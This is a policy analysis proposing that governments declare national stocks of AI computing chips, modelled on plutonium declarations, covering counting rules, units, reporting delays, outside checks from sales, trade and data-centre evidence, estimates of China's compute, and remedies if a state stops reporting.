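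A declaration would need a rule for retired chips, because otherwise a government could reduce its total by calling chips obsolete. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. That is strict for a voluntary scheme. A government could instead publish a yearly reconciliation of purchases, sales and retirements, like the one the United States provides for its surplus plutonium.

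The plutonium rule for shipments would work unchanged for chips, so the sender would keep them on its form until they arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, so most AI chips probably cross at least one border before anyone uses them.

Note (iv) is necessary because a company can use chips in another country over the internet, and a form that showed only where chips were and who owned them would not record this. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), treated such remote access as a way around its restrictions and issued a rule in November to bring controls on it closer to those on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

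### An invented example

Suppose a country hosts a foreign firm's data centre, while its own companies own some chips abroad and rent others there. The country might declare the following in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity as the chips being counted.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Line 1, in storage | 30,000 |
| Line 2, being installed | 60,000 |
| Line 3, in operation | 300,000 |
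| Line 4, elsewhere | 10,000 |
| **Total in the country** | **400,000** |
| Note (i), the foreign firm's data centre | 150,000 |
| Note (ii), its own chips abroad | 50,000 |
| Note (iii), in shipment, already included above | 5,000 |
| Note (iv), rented from foreign owners overseas | 120,000 |

The ownership formula is the same as for plutonium:

**Owned = 400,000 − 150,000 + 50,000 = 300,000**

This calculation excludes the rented chips because they belong to someone else. But the country's companies can use them, so the country has 300,000 + 120,000 = 420,000 chips available. This assumes that the country rents out none of its own chips to foreign customers and that its companies rent none of the chips the foreign firm keeps there.

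Each figure measures a different kind of control. The government could tax, regulate or switch off the 400,000 chips on its territory. Its companies and agencies decide what happens to the 300,000 they own, and they can train models on 420,000 while their rental contracts last. Owning chips does not make a country self-sufficient. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says it is hard to imagine any national compute project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

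As with plutonium, a world total should add up only the chips located in each country. Otherwise it could count the 120,000 rented chips three times: on the lines of the country where they are, in note (ii) of the owner's country and in note (iv) of the renter's.

### Choosing a unit

Countries can all declare plutonium in kilograms, but compute has no equivalent natural unit. The table describes one cluster of 100,000 H100s in five ways.

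| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 |
| Operations per second at 16-bit precision | 9.89 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations per second at 8-bit precision | 1.98 × 10²⁰ |
| Total processing performance | 1.58 billion |
| Electrical power | About 100 megawatts |

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but the chip faster. Scher and colleagues give the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and their worked example of a training run implies about twice that at 8 bits. The power figure is scaled up from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

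An American reporting rule shows why numerical precision matters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. About 101,000 H100s would have reached that threshold at 16-bit precision, but only about 50,500 would have been needed at 8-bit precision. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought the threshold was probably too high for tracking compute in any case.

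Total processing performance largely removes this problem by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,978 × 8 both give 15,824. The US government used this measure in an export rule of January 2025. For some shipments to allied countries, exporters had to send the government a certificate from the recipient before exporting more than 253 million units, according to JD Supra. That is about 16,000 H100s. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct. A more recent American draft returned to counting chips and would probably require prior approval for projects that buy more than 1,000, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

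Chips are easy to count, and owners can match the count to serial numbers, but the count would stay the same if a company replaced every chip with one several times faster. Electricity companies and outside observers can estimate how much electrical power a data centre uses. But power is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and some of the supply runs cooling and other equipment.

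A sensible declaration form would give total compute in H100-equivalents, calculated from total processing performance, along with the number of chips of each main model and their power demand. Readers could then recalculate the total if the H100 became a poor unit of comparison. Even these figures would be a simplification, because memory and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can do.

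### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so almost everything a country has separated still exists unless reactors have used it. Chips become uneconomic within years, which makes old mistakes less serious. The US government was still trying to explain plutonium discrepancies from the 1950s half a century later, but a batch of chips missing from the 2026 accounts would matter little by the late 2030s. However, officials would have to record far more additions and removals each year, and a stable total could hide the replacement of much of the stock.

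Private firms own most AI chips, so governments would need those firms to report their chips before declaring them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Governments could therefore cover most of the stock with reports from a limited number of large companies. Scher and Thiergart would start by requiring large providers to report the location of their data centres to national regulators.

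Companies may object that their capacity is a commercial secret. The Fudan commentary makes a similar complaint about the draft American rule, which it describes as a largely one-way transparency requirement that would force applicants to disclose sensitive details of their data centres. National totals would avoid most of this problem in a country with many owners. They would not in the invented example, because note (i) covers a single foreign firm and would reveal its exact capacity. The government could round the figure or combine it with others, but that would make it harder to work out who owns the capacity.

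An operator can switch a data centre from running a chatbot to military work without moving a chip, whereas a government that wants to put civil plutonium in a weapon has to take it out of a store. American export controls face the same difficulty because, as Baker and colleagues point out, they affect harmless uses of AI chips as well as the military uses they target.

Governments decide for themselves which plutonium is civil. If they could do the same with compute, they could lower the civil total by relabelling a data centre, or use declared civil chips for weapons research without changing the declaration. The declaration would be more informative if it covered all AI chips, whatever their use. Governments would probably resist including military and intelligence sites, although a national total could be published without revealing where those sites are. Scher and Thiergart advise against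 putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because doing so could make verification much harder.

Researchers have not agreed on an amount of compute comparable to the significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kg. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate eight proposals, four of which set no threshold. Among the others, monitoring or licensing would begin at 16 H100s in one, about 100 in another and about 1,000 in a third. Two would also ban larger clusters, one above about 10,000 H100s and the other above about 100,000. The highest of these thresholds is more than 6,000 times the lowest.

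This is partly because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their theoretical speed. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computation, so any fixed threshold becomes less strict over time.

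Without an agreed threshold, governments cannot easily decide how precise a declaration should be. Rounding each line to the nearest 1,000 H100-equivalents could hide 500. That is a trivial amount for a country with 400,000, but it is more than 30 times the cluster size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

### How old an annual figure would be

Plutonium stocks change slowly enough for annual reports. IPFM published its summary of the figures for the end of 2024 in March 2026, 14 months later. The declared stock had grown by only about 5 tonnes, or 1.3 per cent, during 2024, so the delay made little difference to readers.

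Compute is growing much faster. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. If half of the $670 billion went on chips at that price, it would buy nearly 11 million H100s, more than half as many as the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. The comparison is rough because Epoch's count mixes different models and companies will retire some old chips. Newer chips also tend to provide more computation per dollar, so capacity is probably growing faster than this estimate.

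The age of a declaration then determines how far it falls short:

**Current stock ÷ declared stock = (annual growth factor)^(age of the figure in years)**

Japan usually publishes its plutonium figures in August, about eight months after the date they describe. They remain the latest available until the following August, when they are about 20 months old. The table shows how much larger the real stock would be than the declared one after 90 days, eight months and 20 months.

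| Annual growth | 90 days | 8 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (plutonium in 2024) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% | 31% | 97% |
| 100% | 19% | 59% | 217% |
| 200% | 31% | 108% | 524% |

The three higher growth rates are illustrative, but the spending figures suggest that 50 per cent is cautious for the world as a whole. Even at that rate, the stock would have almost doubled by the time a new annual figure replaced the old one. A country's stock could grow much faster during a building programme, since a single new cluster of 100,000 H100s would increase the invented country's stock by a quarter.

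Scher and colleagues propose updates every 90 days, which would keep the gap much smaller if governments also published them promptly. One American plutonium declaration took almost 20 months to arrive, and a quarterly report that late would be as out of date as the figures in the last column of the table.

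## Checking declared compute and preparing for a state that stops reporting

Outsiders could check a declaration of AI compute against more public evidence than they have for most civil plutonium. State-owned companies separated most of that plutonium, and much of it has never left the country that produced it. AI chips come from a few designers, several of which are listed companies that report their revenue every quarter. Many of the chips cross borders, where customs officials record them, and end up in large data centers that use a lot of electricity.

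### Sales and company accounts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch estimates world sales of AI chips from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. For Nvidia, Epoch starts with data-centre revenue, 80 to 85 per cent of which comes from the "Compute" category. It assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of this category is hardware and the rest is software and cloud services. Every $100 billion of data-centre revenue would therefore include $76 billion to $84 billion of hardware, which Epoch converts into a number of chips using chip prices.

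Analysts can test the result against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed for the estimated sales with industry estimates of how much was available. If the chips would have needed more memory than suppliers made, the sales estimate is too high.

Sales figures give a world total but do not divide it by country. Ownership data help because a few companies hold much of the stock. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71 per cent of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Readers could compare an American declaration with estimates for these five companies, after allowing for their data centres abroad.

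### Mirror entries in trade records

Customs statistics for servers already provide something like the mirror entries for plutonium. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. This conversion is rough because a server's value does not show which chips are in it.

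China, the importer, published the higher figure. A state that declares no compute can therefore still publish detailed trade figures that help outsiders estimate its stock, although it could stop publishing those too. Governments could make the comparison much more precise by reporting how many chips of each main model they export to and import from each large trading partner. Companies would probably object, since the figures could reveal individual orders.

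Epoch also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. It puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. These shares do not show who uses the chips. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

Rented compute would need its own matching entry. If the renter's government declares capacity rented from abroad, the host's government should declare capacity rented to foreigners. Outsiders can currently only estimate these amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does so for five leading AI developers, but no public dataset covers every foreign customer of every cloud company.

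### Buildings and electricity

Epoch also looks for the data centres themselves, using satellite images, building permits and other public documents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an initial database of 13 American sites, which had about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is impressive coverage for an independent group, but more than half of the world's AI compute is still at sites outside the database.

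Electricity use can reveal a large misstatement but not a small one. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads make a site's total capacity 20 to 50 per cent higher than that of its computing equipment. Suppose a site draws 70 megawatts on average. Its total capacity would be between 87.5 and 117 megawatts, of which computing equipment would account for 58 to 97 megawatts. To estimate the site's compute from that range, an observer would still need to know which chips were inside.

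These methods work for individual sites in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. National coverage is much poorer. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

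### How wide the estimates for China are

The most detailed public attempt to estimate China's total compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up four sources of compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
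| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

The uncertainty is smallest for legal purchases because the sellers publish accounts. It is much larger for smuggling. Epoch AI puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. News of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme raised the central estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

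About 1.8 million of ChinaTalk's total is in China. That is 9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimated for the world, close to the share Epoch derived from customs records. A companion ChinaTalk article started from the needs of Chinese AI models and also reached about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk relied on Epoch's data for several entries, so its figures are not an independent test of Epoch's, though the agreement is encouraging. ChinaTalk does not expect its total to be accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

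Even so, the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is less than three times the bottom. Estimates of China's separated civil plutonium run from 0.6 to 9 tonnes, a factor of 15, so outsiders may know China's compute better than its civil plutonium.

An official total would narrow the range only if China explained what it counted. According to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the precision. If the quotation is right, that equals 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision, but only 0.8 million at 8-bit precision. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in China, and the 8-bit figure is less than half that estimate.

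### What verification would add

Public evidence can help test whether a national total is plausible, but it can't show what the chips are doing. Proposals for verifying AI agreements are meant to fill that gap. Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research institute RAND, describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of this technology.

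Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to concentrate chips in declared data centres that inspectors can monitor, and to oversee chip production. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have studied how states could verify each other's AI activities while protecting sensitive information. These approaches would all go far beyond declaring a national total, and states would have to let outsiders into some of their most valuable facilities.

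Inspectors could check a detailed register with fairly little work by sampling it. If 1 per cent of the chips listed at a site were missing, a random check of 300 listed chips would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling checks only whether declared chips exist. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would need factory records, intelligence or access to other sites.

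### Designing for a lapse

These checks help little if a government stops reporting, as China did with plutonium. A compute scheme could include several remedies that the 1997 guidelines lack. These remedies differ in cost and in how well they have worked elsewhere.

With a fixed deadline, it would be clear at once when a declaration was late, whereas China's lapse took years to become clear. A deadline for compute would have to be short. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a figure published eight months after the date it describes would cover only 53 per cent of the current stock, compared with 85 per cent after 60 days. To meet a short deadline, governments would sometimes have to publish provisional figures and correct them later. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances sets an annual deadline of 30 September for national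 data, and almost all its parties report. The Arms Trade Treaty also has a deadline, but the share of its parties that report has fallen since the first reports, so a deadline alone does not ensure reporting.

A secretariat could publish a list of missing declarations for almost nothing. The list should give the date each declaration reached the secretariat, so that slow publication, as with Britain's figures for 2023, would not look like a missing report. Governments may dislike appearing on it, especially if they are only slow. The list would mainly make lapses visible sooner. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat records who has reported, but this has not stopped the decline in reporting.

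If China had been required to explain why it stopped declaring its civil plutonium, other states would have had to guess less about its motives. Knowing a state's objection can help others address it, as happened with the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms transfers. China stopped reporting to the register in the late 1990s because the United States was listing arms sales to Taiwan, and returned in 2007 after the United States had dropped those entries. But a government can always cite national security, which explains very little and could give others a respectable excuse to stop.

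Reciprocity has a poorer record. Governments would withhold their own figures from a state that stopped reporting, so that it could not exploit their openness as China has exploited Japan's plutonium total. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The United States then withheld its own detailed data, but Russia did not resume reporting. Withholding would be a weak threat for compute because American companies' accounts already reveal so much, and the public would lose information too. A secretariat might do better by holding all the declarations and releasing them on the same day, so that no government could wait to see the others' figures. But if publication required every declaration, a single state could block it.

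The IAEA could not comment on Japan's omission of the Genkai fuel. A small body with permission to ask questions could compare mirror entries, query unexplained changes and publish the answers. It would need staff and protection from political pressure, and some states might refuse to join a scheme that allowed it to question them. Two existing treaties offer encouraging precedents. Under the 1997 convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, governments submit written questions about one another's national reports. China joined in 2006, so it has accepted questions from other governments about at least part of its nuclear industry. The Montreal Protocol has a committee that takes up missing data with the governments concerned.

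Unlike the guidelines, a compute scheme could reward reporting, for example with faster export licences for chips to countries that declare their stocks. The Montreal Protocol is again a partial precedent, because it combines reporting with a fund that helps developing countries comply. But it is a binding treaty about industrial chemicals, and governments would be more reluctant to disclose an asset with military uses. Linking licences to declarations would also give governments a reason to report whatever figure would secure the licence.

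The incentive might be weakest for China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own chips (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, at least on paper. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so a larger supply of better foreign chips could still be attractive.

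A deadline, a public list and a right to ask questions would probably be the best measures to start with. With them, China's plutonium lapse would have been clear within a year and every late government, including the United States, would have faced the same questions, though China might still have stopped reporting.

### A first step or false assurance

Governments could start declaring compute before anyone agrees on inspections. Each would first have to collect figures from its companies, so even an unverified declaration would leave it with better records. The declaration would also give inspectors a baseline to test later. Declaring a false figure would carry some risk, since later evidence could expose it. ChinaTalk argues that, without a credible number for Chinese compute, judgements about export controls and national security are based on hunches.

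The objection is that a figure can look more reliable than it is. Suppose two states each promised to limit their available compute to 3 million H100-equivalents, and China declared 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's range extends from well below the limit to well above it, so outsiders could not use it to tell whether China was complying. A government that relaxed its own precautions because of the declaration would be taking a serious risk.

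A country might also suffer for reporting honestly, as Japan did when China cited its declared plutonium against it. A rival could likewise cite a fast-growing compute total to claim that a country was preparing for an AI arms race. A government whose companies had imported smuggled chips would have another reason not to declare its compute, because analysts could estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtracting legal purchases and domestic production from the declared total.

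The evidence for exposure is stronger than the evidence for false assurance. Japan's experience is documented, while no government is known to have relaxed its precautions because of a false plutonium declaration, though a successful deception might never be discovered. Exposure would do the United States relatively little harm because outsiders can already estimate most American compute, but China would reveal much more. An unverified declaration from China would therefore be valuable to readers but harder to obtain than an American one.

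Both arguments imply limits on how governments should use the figures. Governments could use unverified declarations to improve estimates, find discrepancies and decide what to ask, but a binding cap on compute would require inspections or some other independent check.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two governments had just held another AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After Trump and President Xi met that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical, except that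 the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

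Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

By early December neither government had announced plans to exchange or publish figures for chips, data centres or total compute. Sharing test methods would reveal something about how each country assesses its models, but not how much compute it has. The dialogue could still give officials a place to discuss a compute declaration, or to ask about a missing one.

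The incident channel is a narrower kind of transparency because a government uses it only when something has gone wrong. If a government sends no alert, the other side cannot tell whether there was no incident or the government chose not to report one. A regular declaration with a deadline would avoid that problem because each government would have to report even when nothing had changed.
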